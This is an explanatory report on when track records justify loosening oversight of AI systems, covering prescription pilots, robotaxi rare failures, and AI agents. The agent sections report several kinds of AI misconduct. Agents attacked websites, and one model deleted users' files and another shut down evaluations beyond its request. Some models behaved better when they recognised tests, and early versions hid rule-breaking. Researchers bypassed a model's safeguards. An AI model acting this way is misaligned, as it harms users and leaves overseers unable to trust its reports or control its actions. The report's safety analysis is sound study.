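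Physicians who check every prescription reach 200 cases in one week, but if they check only 10%, or 20 a week, they need ten weeks. By then the AI has written 2,000 prescriptions, about 60 of them with a significant error, and physicians have seen only about six of those errors. Checking 50 a week would reduce the wait to four weeks and the number of faulty prescriptions to about 24. The 30 extra checks a week may take only a few hours of a physician's time.

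Utah would restore full review much faster after visible harm. Under the terms described by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, a company must report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, and physicians must then resume reviewing every prescription. This is a strong response to a single dramatic failure, but someone has to notice the harm and connect it to the AI, so a gradual rise in poor prescriptions might never trigger it.

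The same problem affects Doctronic's monthly reports on the renewal pilot. KSL's *Should AI be allowed to renew prescriptions?* reports that the state could modify or cancel the pilot based on them. The most informative figure in them is how often physicians agree with the AI. In the third stage, physicians check only 5–10% of renewals, so the same amount of use will produce far fewer cases from which to calculate that figure. The company will also survey patient satisfaction, but patients can be satisfied with a fast renewal even when the drug is wrong.

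Most of the state's measures of benefit are also due in the later stages. If health outcomes improved after physicians reduced their review, the state would have trouble telling whether the AI's decisions were good or patients were getting their medicine more reliably. It could keep a small random group of patients under full review and compare their outcomes with everyone else's. Reviewing that group would also show how often physicians still catch something the AI missed.

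Some evidence can be collected without physicians checking prescriptions. Nolla's patients have weekly check-ins, and the company refers those who aren't improving to a clinician. If Nolla recorded the results for every patient, including those who stopped responding, the state could keep measuring common side effects and failed treatments after reducing physician review. Doctronic could contact a random sample of patients a month after renewal and ask about side effects, hospital visits and changes in their other medicines. It would also need laboratory results to detect harm that patients wouldn't notice, such as slowly worsening kidney function.

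## Rare failures that the record has not sampled

However long physicians check every prescription, they can find only the kinds of error that have already occurred. A system may have thousands of other ways to fail, each too rare to have appeared yet, and together these can account for most of its risk.

### Estimating the hazards nobody has met

A robotaxi service might face 1,000 types of hazard, such as a flooded underpass or a police officer waving traffic through a red light. If each type arises about once per million trips, the service meets one of them about once every 1,000 trips. After 100,000 trips it has had about 100 such encounters, involving about 95 types. If engineers fixed all 95 perfectly, the cars would still meet one of the other 905 about once every 1,100 trips, so the fixes would have removed less than 10% of the risk.

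The engineers can't count the types they haven't seen, but they can estimate the total risk from those types by dividing the number of types seen exactly once by the number of trips. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) traces this method to I. J. Good and Alan Turing's work on the Enigma ciphers.

To see why this works, suppose a failure type has probability p per trip. The chance of seeing it exactly once in n trips is np(1 − p)^(n−1). Dividing by n gives p(1 − p)^(n−1), which is the type's probability multiplied by the chance that it hasn't appeared in n − 1 trips. Summing over all types gives the average risk from types still unseen after n − 1 trips, which is almost the same as the average after n trips.

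In the example, about 90 of the 95 types would have appeared exactly once. Dividing 90 by 100,000 gives about one new hazard per 1,100 trips, which matches the true figure. Chance would typically move the estimate up or down by about a tenth.

The method can distinguish between two fleets whose records look equally bad. Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, imagines two fleets that each meet a dangerous surprise about once per million miles. One faces 100 kinds of surprise and the other 100,000 much rarer kinds. After a billion miles of testing, the Good–Turing estimate separates them:

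| | 100 kinds of surprise | 100,000 kinds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Surprises so far | about 1,000 | about 1,000 |
| Kinds seen | all 100 | about 995 |
| Kinds seen exactly once | almost none | about 990 |
| Estimated new kinds per million miles | almost none | 0.99 |
| Miles between surprises after every fix | extremely long | 1.01 million |

The first fleet could become very safe, while the second would have improved by 1% even though its engineers had fixed nearly a thousand faults. A regulator can't tell the two apart from the number of faults fixed alone, so it should also ask how many of those faults had occurred before.

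### When the estimate fails

The estimate assumes that trips are independent and that future trips will resemble past ones. It also depends on how engineers sort failures into types. If they put every problem near roadworks into one type, that type soon has many entries and the estimate falls, even if each problem needs a different fix. A safer rule is to count a failure as new unless an existing fix would have prevented it.

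An estimate of zero can also mislead. If a service has completed 100,000 trips without a failure, no type of failure has appeared exactly once, so the estimate is zero. By the rule of three, the chance of a failure could still be as high as three in 100,000 per trip. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the method's worst-case squared error at about 0.61/n. After 100,000 trips, the typical error for the least favorable mix of hazards is therefore about one in 400, larger than the risk in the example.

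A developer needs an upper bound that stays valid even if they check it every day and stop testing as soon as the bound looks good. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) builds one from an imaginary series of bets.

In a simple version, a gambler starts with $1 and bets that the chance of a new kind of failure in each session is below 10%. A session with nothing new multiplies the gambler's money by 1.1, and a session with a new kind of failure multiplies it by 0.1. If the true chance is 10% or more, the game is fair at best, so the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. Reaching $20 therefore shows, at 95% confidence, that the chance is below 10%. A gambler who sees nothing new gets there in 32 sessions. The full method averages over many gamblers, who bet different amounts and start at different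 times.

Li and colleagues sorted about 5,000 real sessions with AI coding agents into 538 kinds of failure. When they sampled these sessions at random, they needed 3,045 on average to show that the chance of a new kind of failure had fallen below 10%, even though it was only about 15% at the start.

A system may also do badly in conditions that have come up only two or three times. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) therefore extends the Good–Turing estimate to include conditions that have appeared fewer times than a chosen minimum.

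### When the largest events matter most

None of these estimates accounts for how much harm a new failure would do. Suppose that ordinary crashes kill one person per million trips, and that an undiscovered fault has a one-in-ten-million chance per trip of causing a disaster that kills 100. There is about a 90% chance that the fault would cause no disaster in a million trips. But it adds ten deaths per million trips on average, so a record that shows one death would leave out more than 90% of the expected harm. Ruling out a fault this rare at 95% confidence would take 30 million trips without a disaster.

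Statisticians call harm heavy-tailed when very large events are common enough to contribute much of the total. For example, among 1,000 fatal accidents, 100 might kill at least ten people, ten might kill at least 100, and one might kill 1,000, the largest number possible. If the sizes in between follow the same pattern, the ten largest accidents cause about 40% of the deaths. A record of 50 of these accidents has about a 60% chance of including none of those ten. Such a record would typically average fewer than five deaths per accident, when the true average is about eight.

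A longer record helps, but no amount of sampling can cap the average harm unless the harm from a single event is also capped. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their own method has this limitation, since an event too unlikely to detect could still dominate the average. A regulator can solve this only by limiting the worst case. After a million trips without a failure, the rule of three gives an upper bound of three failures per million trips. That means up to 300 deaths per million trips if each failure could kill 100 people, but only up to 12 if each could kill at most four.

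A robotaxi carries only a few people, so a single crash rarely kills many. Very large losses would more likely come from many cars failing at once.

### Koopman's case against waiting for every surprise

In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman compares rare road situations with lottery prizes. Someone who studied a million lottery tickets would probably not find a grand prize winner, and might conclude that there was no grand prize. Severe crashes are similarly rare per mile, and a car's training data may contain nothing like the situation that causes the next one.

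He argues that such situations are practically endless, partly because ordinary things can combine in unusual ways. If a pedestrian is resting a hand on the pole of a stop sign, the car should stop and then go. But if a construction worker is holding the pole, the car has to wait until the worker turns the sign around. The car may have seen thousands of people, poles and stop signs without learning the difference.

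Koopman therefore doubts that companies can reach acceptable safety just by driving, finding failures and fixing them. He thinks catching enough rare situations is "easily a decade away", if it is possible at all. This is his judgment, since nobody has measured how heavy the tail is. Waymo's low rate of serious crashes suggests that its cars handle most rare situations without hurting anyone, but not that they handle all of them well.

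### One blackout, hundreds of cars

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars are supposed to treat a dark light as a four-way stop. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they crossed more than 7,000 such lights that day. But a car sometimes sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it can go, and waits for the answer.

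Waymo (2026) told California regulators that 829 of its vehicles drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. At about 5 p.m., requests began to rise far above normal and answers slowed. Some cars waited at intersections, adding to the congestion, and Waymo suspended the service about an hour later. Its vehicles made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes, though not all at dark signals.

SFCTA, San Francisco's transportation authority, reports that people had to retrieve Waymo vehicles manually at least 63 times. Robotaxis delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters responding to two fires, including the one at the substation.

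A small change in demand can cause this kind of failure. If 20 remote workers each answered one request a minute, they could handle 1,200 an hour. If 800 cars each made one request an hour, they would get answers quickly. If each car made two requests an hour, the backlog would grow by 400 an hour. Waymo says the procedure had worked in smaller outages, so that experience would have been falsely reassuring about a larger one.

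The crash statistics didn't show this risk either, because a car that delays an ambulance by standing still doesn't change them. Earlier that month, BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* cited Waymo's figures of 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers and 91% fewer serious ones.

More driving on ordinary days wouldn't have helped much, because exposure to citywide blackouts depends on how many occur, not on miles driven. If a city averages one large outage every five years, a new service has about an 82% chance of getting through its first year without one, whether it runs ten cars or a thousand. Even 15 years in that city would include only about three. Operating in many cities provides experience faster, as long as the cities don't all lose power at once.

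Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals and a way to tell its cars that an area has lost power. These changes should help in the next blackout. But an earthquake could bring different problems, such as damaged roads and failed phone networks, and leave hundreds of robotaxis frozen, as Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warns.

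### The same fault in every car

Cars that share software can share a fault without failing at the same moment. In August 2025, Waymo released software that changed how its cars predicted what other road users would do. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), some cars stopped for a school bus, then incorrectly detected that they were blocking it and drove on while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out.

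Waymo recalled all 3,067 vehicles with the software. It knew of 12 traffic citations but no collisions. The first known violation came on September 22, after most of the fleet had received the release. The corrected software did not reach every vehicle until November 17. Miles driven before the August release could not have revealed this fault, because that release triggered it.

The problem continued after Waymo fixed the known fault. The NTSB, the US transport accident investigator, is examining cases in Austin from January 2026. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate. Coglianese (2026) reports in *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* that most of the incidents NHTSA is considering happened after Waymo said it had updated every car. St-Pierre (2026) reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* that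 Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March.

The flooded-road fault lasted much longer. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo in San Antonio detected deep water on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed and drove in. The Washington Times (2026) reports that the flood swept it away. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 vehicles, the earliest built in March 2022. By April 2026, Waymo's cars had driven more than 200 million miles with nobody behind the wheel. Very few of those miles can have tested how a car handles a flooded, high-speed road.

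Another hazard, freeway closures, led to two recalls in five months. In June 2026, Waymo recalled more than 3,800 vehicles after some drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. In November, it recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles after robotaxis entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

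The calculation with 1,000 hazards assumed that every fix works, which these cases show was too optimistic. If only half of the fixes worked, trying to fix 95 types of hazard would remove less than 5% of the risk.

Shared software also has a large advantage over human drivers, because a company can change the behavior of every car at once. On the day of the San Antonio flood, Waymo restricted where and when all 3,791 vehicles could drive.

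### Testing for what hasn't happened

Scenario testing lets engineers create a rare situation on purpose. One staged flood can reveal more about how a car handles deep water than millions of miles on dry roads. But engineers can test only what they have thought of, a limit Koopman notes for both closed-course tests and simulation. A test can also be too small. The blackout problem arose from hundreds of cars requesting help, so a test of one car at one dark traffic light would probably have missed it.

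Engineers can roughly estimate how many hazards their list omits by having two teams write separate lists. If each team lists 200 hazards and 40 appear on both lists, there are probably about 1,000 in total (200 × 200 / 40), and the two lists together cover only 360. But this assumes that the teams think independently. Engineers with similar training tend to list the same hazards, which makes the estimated total too low.

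Simulation lets engineers test a known hazard many more times and estimate how often it causes harm. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* points out that almost all the effort in random testing goes to safe cases. Suppose the car ahead brakes violently once in 100,000 trips, and one in ten of those cases ends in a crash. Engineers would need to simulate about 100 million random trips to see 100 crashes, but only about 1,000 trips if every one included violent braking. They could then multiply the 10% crash rate by the one-in-100,000 frequency of violent braking to get one crash per million trips.

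That answer depends on knowing how often cars really brake that way. If they did so three times as often as assumed, the true crash rate would be three times the estimate. The answer also assumes that simulated cars, sensors and people behave enough like real ones, which is hardest to check in the rare situations that matter most.

### Learning from harmless encounters

Near misses let a company find some hazards before they hurt anyone. The service with 1,000 hazards described earlier would have about 10,000 encounters with them over ten million trips. If one encounter in 20 hurt one person, about 500 people would be hurt. If engineers noticed every encounter and fixed each hazard after meeting it once, the number would fall to about 50.

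In *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) describe a safety argument of this kind, in which a company reports unusual situations and responds before a similar one causes a loss. They warn that the argument has to account for many cars meeting the same hazard at once. During the blackout, hundreds of cars met the same conditions within hours, so no engineer could have fixed the problem between the first encounter and the second. The school-bus fault allowed more time, but eight weeks passed between the first known violation and the end of the repair.

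### Recognizing the unfamiliar

A car could also detect that it doesn't understand a situation, then slow down, stop or ask for help. Unlike the other tests, this can work for hazards that nobody has listed. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) argues that automated vehicles will need this ability to stay safe. If a detector caught 90% of unfamiliar hazards and the car then responded correctly 95% of the time, it would handle about 86% of unfamiliar hazards safely. By comparison, in the example with 1,000 hazards, finding and fixing problems over 100,000 trips removed less than 10% of the risk.

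The 90% detection rate is hard to achieve. Koopman warns that machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident in situations they weren't trained for, so a car may fail to request help when it needs it. A sensitive detector also raises false alarms. If hazards arose once per 1,000 trips and the detector raised a false alarm on 2% of trips, remote workers would get about 22 false alarms for each real hazard it caught.

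Asking for help works only if someone can give the right answer in time. Koopman (2026) describes a case in Austin on January 12, 2026, in which a robotaxi asked a remote assistant whether a vehicle was a school bus with active signals. The assistant said no, and the car drove past the bus. In San Antonio, the car detected the water and still drove in. In San Francisco, the requests for help were part of the problem. A regulator should therefore test the cars and the remote staff together, including during a surge in requests.

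### Staying out of danger

Restricting operating conditions can reduce risk before anyone knows how to fix a fault. After the San Antonio flood, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from fast roads that might flood. This is probably the most dependable of the remedies, because it doesn't rely on the car to handle the hazard.

Restricting driverless cars in dangerous conditions works only if someone recognizes those conditions in advance and the cars follow the restriction. Forecasts can warn of heavy rain but not of a substation fire. A company can prepare for such surprises by limiting how many cars operate in one neighborhood, so that fewer can block its streets. Releasing new software to a few cars first also limits the harm from a fault, though a short trial will probably miss a fault that appears once in a million trips.

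### Extrapolating from the worst events so far

Extreme-value theory uses the most severe events on record to estimate how often worse ones will occur. Engineers might collect a fleet's hardest impacts, choose a high threshold and fit a curve to everything above it. Under fairly general conditions, the chance that such an impact exceeds the threshold by more than y is approximately:

(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

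Here σ sets the scale and ξ determines how heavy the tail is. At ξ = 0, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ). The formula gives an estimate for impacts harder than any the fleet has had, which a simple count can't provide.

The estimate is very sensitive to ξ. The chance that an impact above the threshold exceeds it by more than ten times σ is one in 22,000 if ξ is 0 but one in 243 if ξ is 0.2. With 100 impacts above the threshold, engineers could typically estimate ξ only to within about 0.2, so the same record could be consistent with either figure.

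The method also assumes that worse events will have the same kinds of causes as the recorded ones. A curve fitted to ordinary collisions can help estimate how much worse such collisions might get, but it can't predict what would happen if a faulty update disabled the brakes of every car.

### People fail in rare situations too

Comparing a robotaxi's worst moments with a human driver's average ones would be unfair. In the Austin case, three human-driven vehicles also passed the stopped school bus. Before deciding on the first recall, Waymo's safety board looked at how often people illegally pass school buses. Human drivers also get stuck in blackouts and drive into floods, and some drive drunk or fall asleep at the wheel.

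A fair comparison would include the rare failures of both human and automated drivers, but people have a much longer record. Americans drive roughly three trillion miles each year, about 11,000 times Waymo's rider-only total through June 2026. A situation that arises once in 100 billion miles happens to American drivers about 30 times a year, so their crash statistics already include it, while Waymo's cars have probably never encountered it.

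People also tend to fail separately, so when one driver is drunk, thousands of others aren't impaired at the same moment as a result. Koopman points out that people who meet something strange often sense that it is wrong, slow down and work out what to do. They do this imperfectly, but it protects them in situations they weren't trained for.

Waymo's cars have had about 0.2 fewer serious crashes per million miles than human drivers, or about 42 fewer a year at 4 million miles a week. A fleet-wide failure that happened once a decade would have to cause about 420 serious crashes to cancel this advantage, which means about one in eleven of Waymo's 4,488 vehicles would have to crash seriously in a single event. A backlog of requests for help is very unlikely to do that, but a faulty update to the brakes might. The record has not yet shown an advantage over human drivers in deaths, so a much smaller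 disaster could leave the public worse off on that measure.

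## Track records of general-purpose AI agents

AI agents are systems with tools that let them act, for example by running code or controlling a computer. Their developers have records of millions of these actions, but calculating a failure rate from them is much harder than it is for driverless cars. A driverless car does one job, so its operator can count miles and crashes, while an agent might fix a program, search a customer database and send an email within an hour.

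### What to count

Anthropic can follow whole sessions in Claude Code, its own programming agent. When other companies build agents on its Claude models, it sees only separate requests, which it can't reliably group into sessions. For those agents, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) therefore analyzes 998,481 tool calls, which are single actions such as running a command or editing a file.

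An agent with a low rate of harmful actions per tool call can still have a high rate per task, because one task can take many calls. If an agent does something harmful once in 100,000 tool calls, a task that takes ten calls goes wrong about one time in 10,000, and a task that takes 1,000 calls goes wrong about one time in 100.

Most calls also can't do lasting damage. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of the calls in its sample were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If a million calls caused no serious harm, the upper bound by the rule of three would be one harmful call in 333,000. But only about 8,000 of those calls would be irreversible, and the bound for them would be one in 2,700.

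### What counts as a failure

A reviewer has to know what the user asked for to recognize a failure, because an agent that deletes a file may be doing what the user wanted. Anthropic's researchers couldn't read the underlying data for privacy reasons, so they had Claude classify the agents' tool calls. Anthropic believes that many of the apparent data thefts were tests, so some of the apparent harm may not have been real.

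*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that developers contribute to public databases of AI incidents voluntarily, so the entries usually omit sensitive material such as the reasoning an agent wrote before it acted. Without that reasoning, investigators may not be able to tell whether the agent misunderstood an instruction or deliberately tried to get around a rule.

### New versions and harder tasks

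Between April and August 2026, Anthropic's Opus models went from version 4.6 to 4.7, 4.8 and then 5. Each new version, like a software update to a car, raises the question of how much of the earlier track record still applies.

Users also give a better agent harder work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos Preview compares this to mountaineering. An expert guide can put clients in more danger than a careless novice, because people hire the expert for more difficult climbs. Anthropic considered Mythos Preview its best-behaved model so far, but thought it probably also posed the greatest risk of harmful actions nobody had asked for.

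Suppose an agent fails on 1% of hard tasks and 0.1% of easy ones, and one task in ten is hard. It fails on 0.19% of tasks overall. A new version halves both failure rates, and users respond by giving it hard tasks half the time. The overall failure rate rises to about 0.28%, although the new version is safer on both kinds of task. A developer can avoid this confusion by reporting separate rates for easy and hard tasks, if it can find a stable way to measure difficulty.

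Harder tasks also get less supervision. In Anthropic's study, people were involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, but only 67% on complex ones. Approving each step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds of steps.

### How users loosen supervision

Claude Code originally asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let it approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, a share that rose to more than 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted it in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between a user's messages), compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic attributes this to experienced users watching for trouble instead of checking each step.

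These figures measure how much people trust the agent, not whether that trust is justified. Users who had a bad experience may have quit before their 750th session. Some of those who stayed may simply have found the setting that turns off the prompts. The extra interruptions could reflect closer attention or more problems on harder tasks. Most importantly, the study didn't measure whether sessions with less supervision caused more harm.

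Anthropic has some evidence of better results among its own staff. From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. This is a good reason to expect Claude Code to finish more tasks, but a success rate provides little information about rare, severe mistakes.

A user's approval is also poor evidence that an action was safe. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. In an experiment, Anthropic replaced one request per session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of 1,053 paid testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

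If people approve 97% of all commands and 86% of dangerous ones, an approved command is only about a tenth less likely to be dangerous than the average command. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than real users. Even so, a developer shouldn't count approved actions as successes.

### Replacing the user with an automated check

In August 2026, Anthropic used this experiment to justify making "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its subscriptions. In this mode, a separate AI system reviews each action and blocks risky ones. That system blocked 937 of the same 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. The testers refused six of the 116 it missed, so combining the two would have raised the share blocked to only 89.6%.

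This is strong evidence that the automated check beats the kind of human review it replaced, at least for obvious dangers, but it doesn't show how often the agent causes harm in real use. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

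That comparison depends on how many sessions of each kind were flagged. If the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, the rates across all sessions would be 0.063% and 0.072%, and auto mode would look slightly worse. Users also chose their own mode, perhaps for different kinds of work. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to systems that customers rely on.

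### OpenAI's incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI was testing the agents internally, without the safeguards it uses for public products. The attack is therefore better evidence of how well OpenAI contains its agents and notices trouble than of how its released products perform, and it is not part of those products' track record. The company admitted that early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

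In September, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had reached 12 more websites. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports that OpenAI had notified over 100 organizations of "misaligned agent activity" by September 26. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes four further incidents, two of which OpenAI rated "critical" but did not discover or disclose until months later.

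Customers have also reported harm from a released model. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) records cases from July in which GPT-5.6 Sol deleted users' files and entire databases without their consent.

These reports prove that such failures happen, and they set a minimum for how many there have been. Like reports about medical devices, they can't be used to calculate a rate, because OpenAI hasn't said how much its agents were used. Even the number of incidents is unclear, since one runaway agent can affect many organizations. But if a regulator capped the total number of serious incidents, the count alone could show that a company had exceeded the cap. The regulator should give little weight to a clean record from the latest months, because serious incidents, like missed cancers, can take months to surface.

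Incident counts also depend on how much companies disclose. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, compiled by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, includes 13 incidents from the Mythos Preview system card but only one from the Opus 4.6 card. Yet Anthropic says Mythos Preview takes unwanted high-stakes actions less often than Opus 4.6. The difference in counts probably has more to do with how much Anthropic wrote about each model than with how the models behaved. METR warns that it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or didn't disclose.

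No US law requires OpenAI to disclose such incidents, according to Fortune (2026). The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents within 15 days, and the worst within two days. In September, OpenAI introduced a voluntary reporting system in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports. Outsiders could calculate incident rates if the company also published how many tasks its agents had performed and how many of those it had monitored.

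### Models that recognize tests

Developers can fill gaps in the field record with tests, but the results may mislead if a model behaves differently when it recognizes a test. Anthropic looked for signs of recognition in Mythos Preview's written answers and internal activity. It found them in 7.6% of turns in its automated safety tests, and unclear signs in another 9.4%. In most of the clear cases, the model wrote nothing about being tested. In ordinary internal use, seven of about 2,700 turns (0.3%) showed such signs.

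The model recognized that it was being tested especially often in some of the most important tests, such as those that gave it a lot of autonomy when the stakes were high. Anthropic also suppressed the internal patterns linked to this recognition in an earlier version of the model. That version then misbehaved moderately more, mostly by helping people with harmful requests, but still less than Opus 4.6. Recognizing tests had therefore probably made the results look somewhat better.

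A model's ability to recognize tests could greatly weaken the statistical evidence they provide. Suppose a model passes 1,000 tests but recognizes 900 of them, and always behaves well when it recognizes a test. Only the other 100 tests show how it behaves when it sees no sign of a test, so the upper confidence bound on its failure rate in that case is 3%, not 0.3%.

Field use can reveal problems that tests miss. While its staff used Mythos Preview, Anthropic saw a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all of them with earlier versions of the model. In one, a researcher asked the model to stop a single evaluation, and it shut down similar evaluations for every user. The automated tests had not revealed how severe such mistakes could be, because long sessions on networked computers were hard to simulate.

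If a model behaved better when it detected monitoring, its good record from monitored use would not carry over once the developer reduced that monitoring. Some early versions of Mythos Preview tried to hide that they had broken a rule. Anthropic's monitoring found clear cases of this in fewer than one in a million Claude Code transcripts, but that figure excludes any cases the monitoring missed.

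### Forecasting behavior too rare to see

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate how often a model will do something that it hasn't done in a small test. They use the fact that a model can answer the same query in different ways. A query that gets a harmless answer today may have a small chance of getting a harmful one tomorrow. The method has four steps:

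1. Collect a sample of queries, such as 1,000 attempts to obtain instructions for making a poison gas.
2. Estimate the probability p that each query produces the harmful behavior, for example by generating many answers to it.
3. Take the ten queries with the highest probabilities, convert each p to −log(−log p), and plot it against the logarithm of how rare such a risky query is.
4. Fit a straight line and extend it to queries too rare to appear in the sample.

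Suppose the riskiest 1% of queries each have at least a 0.01% chance of producing the behavior, and the riskiest 0.1% have at least a 0.1% chance. Under extreme-value theory, which can also be used to estimate crashes harder than any on record, these chances follow a straight line once rescaled. Extending that line gives about 0.6% for the riskiest one in 10,000 queries and 2% for the riskiest one in 100,000.

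In tests on four Claude models, Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. In a test that used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, this rose to 86%. Forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method based on the whole sample. Low forecasts are the dangerous kind because they make a model look safer than it is.

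A forecast error of up to tenfold could still decide whether a model passes. If the limit is one harmful answer per million queries and the forecast is one per three million, the true rate could be above or below the limit. Small risks also add up. If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, there is a 63% chance that at least one will.

The method assumes that future queries resemble the sample, but attackers adapt and users find new uses. The forecasts reached at most about a thousand times beyond the sample, while popular models handle billions of queries a day. The method also works only for behavior that someone has thought to look for. Jones and colleagues tested it on choices such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown, but they used multiple-choice questions, and a model's answers may not match its actions as an agent. Estimating p for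 an agent could also require repeating an hours-long task many times.

They suggest updating the forecast during deployment to estimate how much longer use can continue at low risk. This would resemble a confidence horizon but would use information from answers that came close to being harmful.

### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

Anthropic appears to have expanded access to its Mythos models as it gained experience with them. In April 2026, the company withheld Mythos Preview from the public because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. *Project Glasswing* gave access to launch partners such as Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organizations that maintain important software. Anthropic said its scaling policy, which sets safety conditions for powerful models, did not require it to restrict access.

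In an April statement quoted by Willison, a software developer, Anthropic said that before widening access it needed safeguards that could block the most dangerous outputs. It planned to try them on a less risky Opus model. Anthropic did not make wider access depend on a period of safe use.

On June 9, the company released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public. Anthropic said its safeguards were now "robust enough for a general release". Separate AI systems would detect requests about subjects such as hacking and biology and pass them to a weaker model. As evidence, the company cited tests, including one in which paid outside researchers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak (a technique that unlocks a wide range of harmful behavior) and found none. The UK AI Security Institute had made progress toward one in a short trial.

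By the rule of three, 1,000 hours of testing without finding a universal jailbreak rules out only discovery rates above about one per 330 hours of similar effort. A few hundred attackers could put in that many hours in a day.

The announcement described what Glasswing partners had achieved with Mythos Preview but gave no failure rate from their two months of use. Such a rate would have been of limited help in judging a general release, because the main danger was that criminals would misuse the model, and the partners were companies trying to secure their own software. Their record could show how often the model made mistakes for legitimate users, but not how well the new safeguards would resist an attack.

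Anthropic strengthened its monitoring as it widened access. It began keeping all traffic on these models for 30 days, including from business customers, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests.

The US government intervened three days after the release. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that researchers at Amazon had bypassed the safeguards and got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, show how to exploit one. On June 12, the government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

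Anthropic argued that the bypass was minor because several weaker models could find the same flaws. It still trained a new safeguard that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked more harmless requests. Government researchers tested the safeguards, and the restrictions ended on June 30. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day.

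## Writing a rule for relaxing, holding or tightening the bar

A regulator or company can write the rule for changing the bar before the data arrive, when nobody knows whom the rule will favor. Anthropic widened access to its Mythos models without first saying what record would justify it. Suppose a pharmacy chain wants an AI to renew prescriptions, making 100,000 decisions a month. Physicians will check every decision at first, and the chain wants them to check fewer as the record grows.

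### What to settle in advance

1. Fix the risk standard. Here it is one serious error per 10,000 decisions, or ten a month. It stays the same at every step.
2. Define failures by severity. A serious error might be a renewal that could put a patient in the hospital. People who don't work for the developer should classify each case, and a doubtful case counts as serious until they resolve it.
3. Name the unit of exposure and the conditions covered. The unit here is one renewal decision, for adults taking the listed drugs, made by the current software. A new class of drug needs its own record.
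4. Set the evidence for each step. Physicians first check every renewal before it takes effect. After one successful test they check a random 20% afterward, and after a second test a random 5%.
5. Decide what nobody may relax. The chain must always report serious errors, keep complete logs, review at least 5% of decisions and be able to stop the system at once.
6. Write the triggers for reversal. Each trigger needs a response, a deadline and the evidence required to return to the lighter level of review.

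The fifth decision protects the others, because a regulator who has given up the logs or the random sample can't find out that an earlier relaxation was a mistake. The sixth should include events too rare to measure as a rate. For example, one death that the AI probably caused could trigger an immediate return to full review, whatever the error rate.

### Why the first good month is misleading

The obvious evidence requirement is that the 95% upper confidence bound be no higher than the standard. After one month of full review, that test allows at most four serious errors. An AI that only just meets the standard has no more than a 5% chance of passing on any one date.

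But if the chain checks the growing record every month and relaxes review the first time the AI passes, the AI has about a 16% chance of passing at some point in the first year. The observed error rate fluctuates by chance, and the chain relaxes review at the first low enough point without waiting to see whether the rate goes back up.

Restarting the count after each bad month is even worse. The AI then has a 2.9% chance each month of making four errors or fewer, and about a 30% chance of doing so at least once in a year.

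The chain could avoid the problem by choosing one date and testing only then. Waiting for that date wastes time when the AI is clearly good, and could leave a clearly bad one in use for months.

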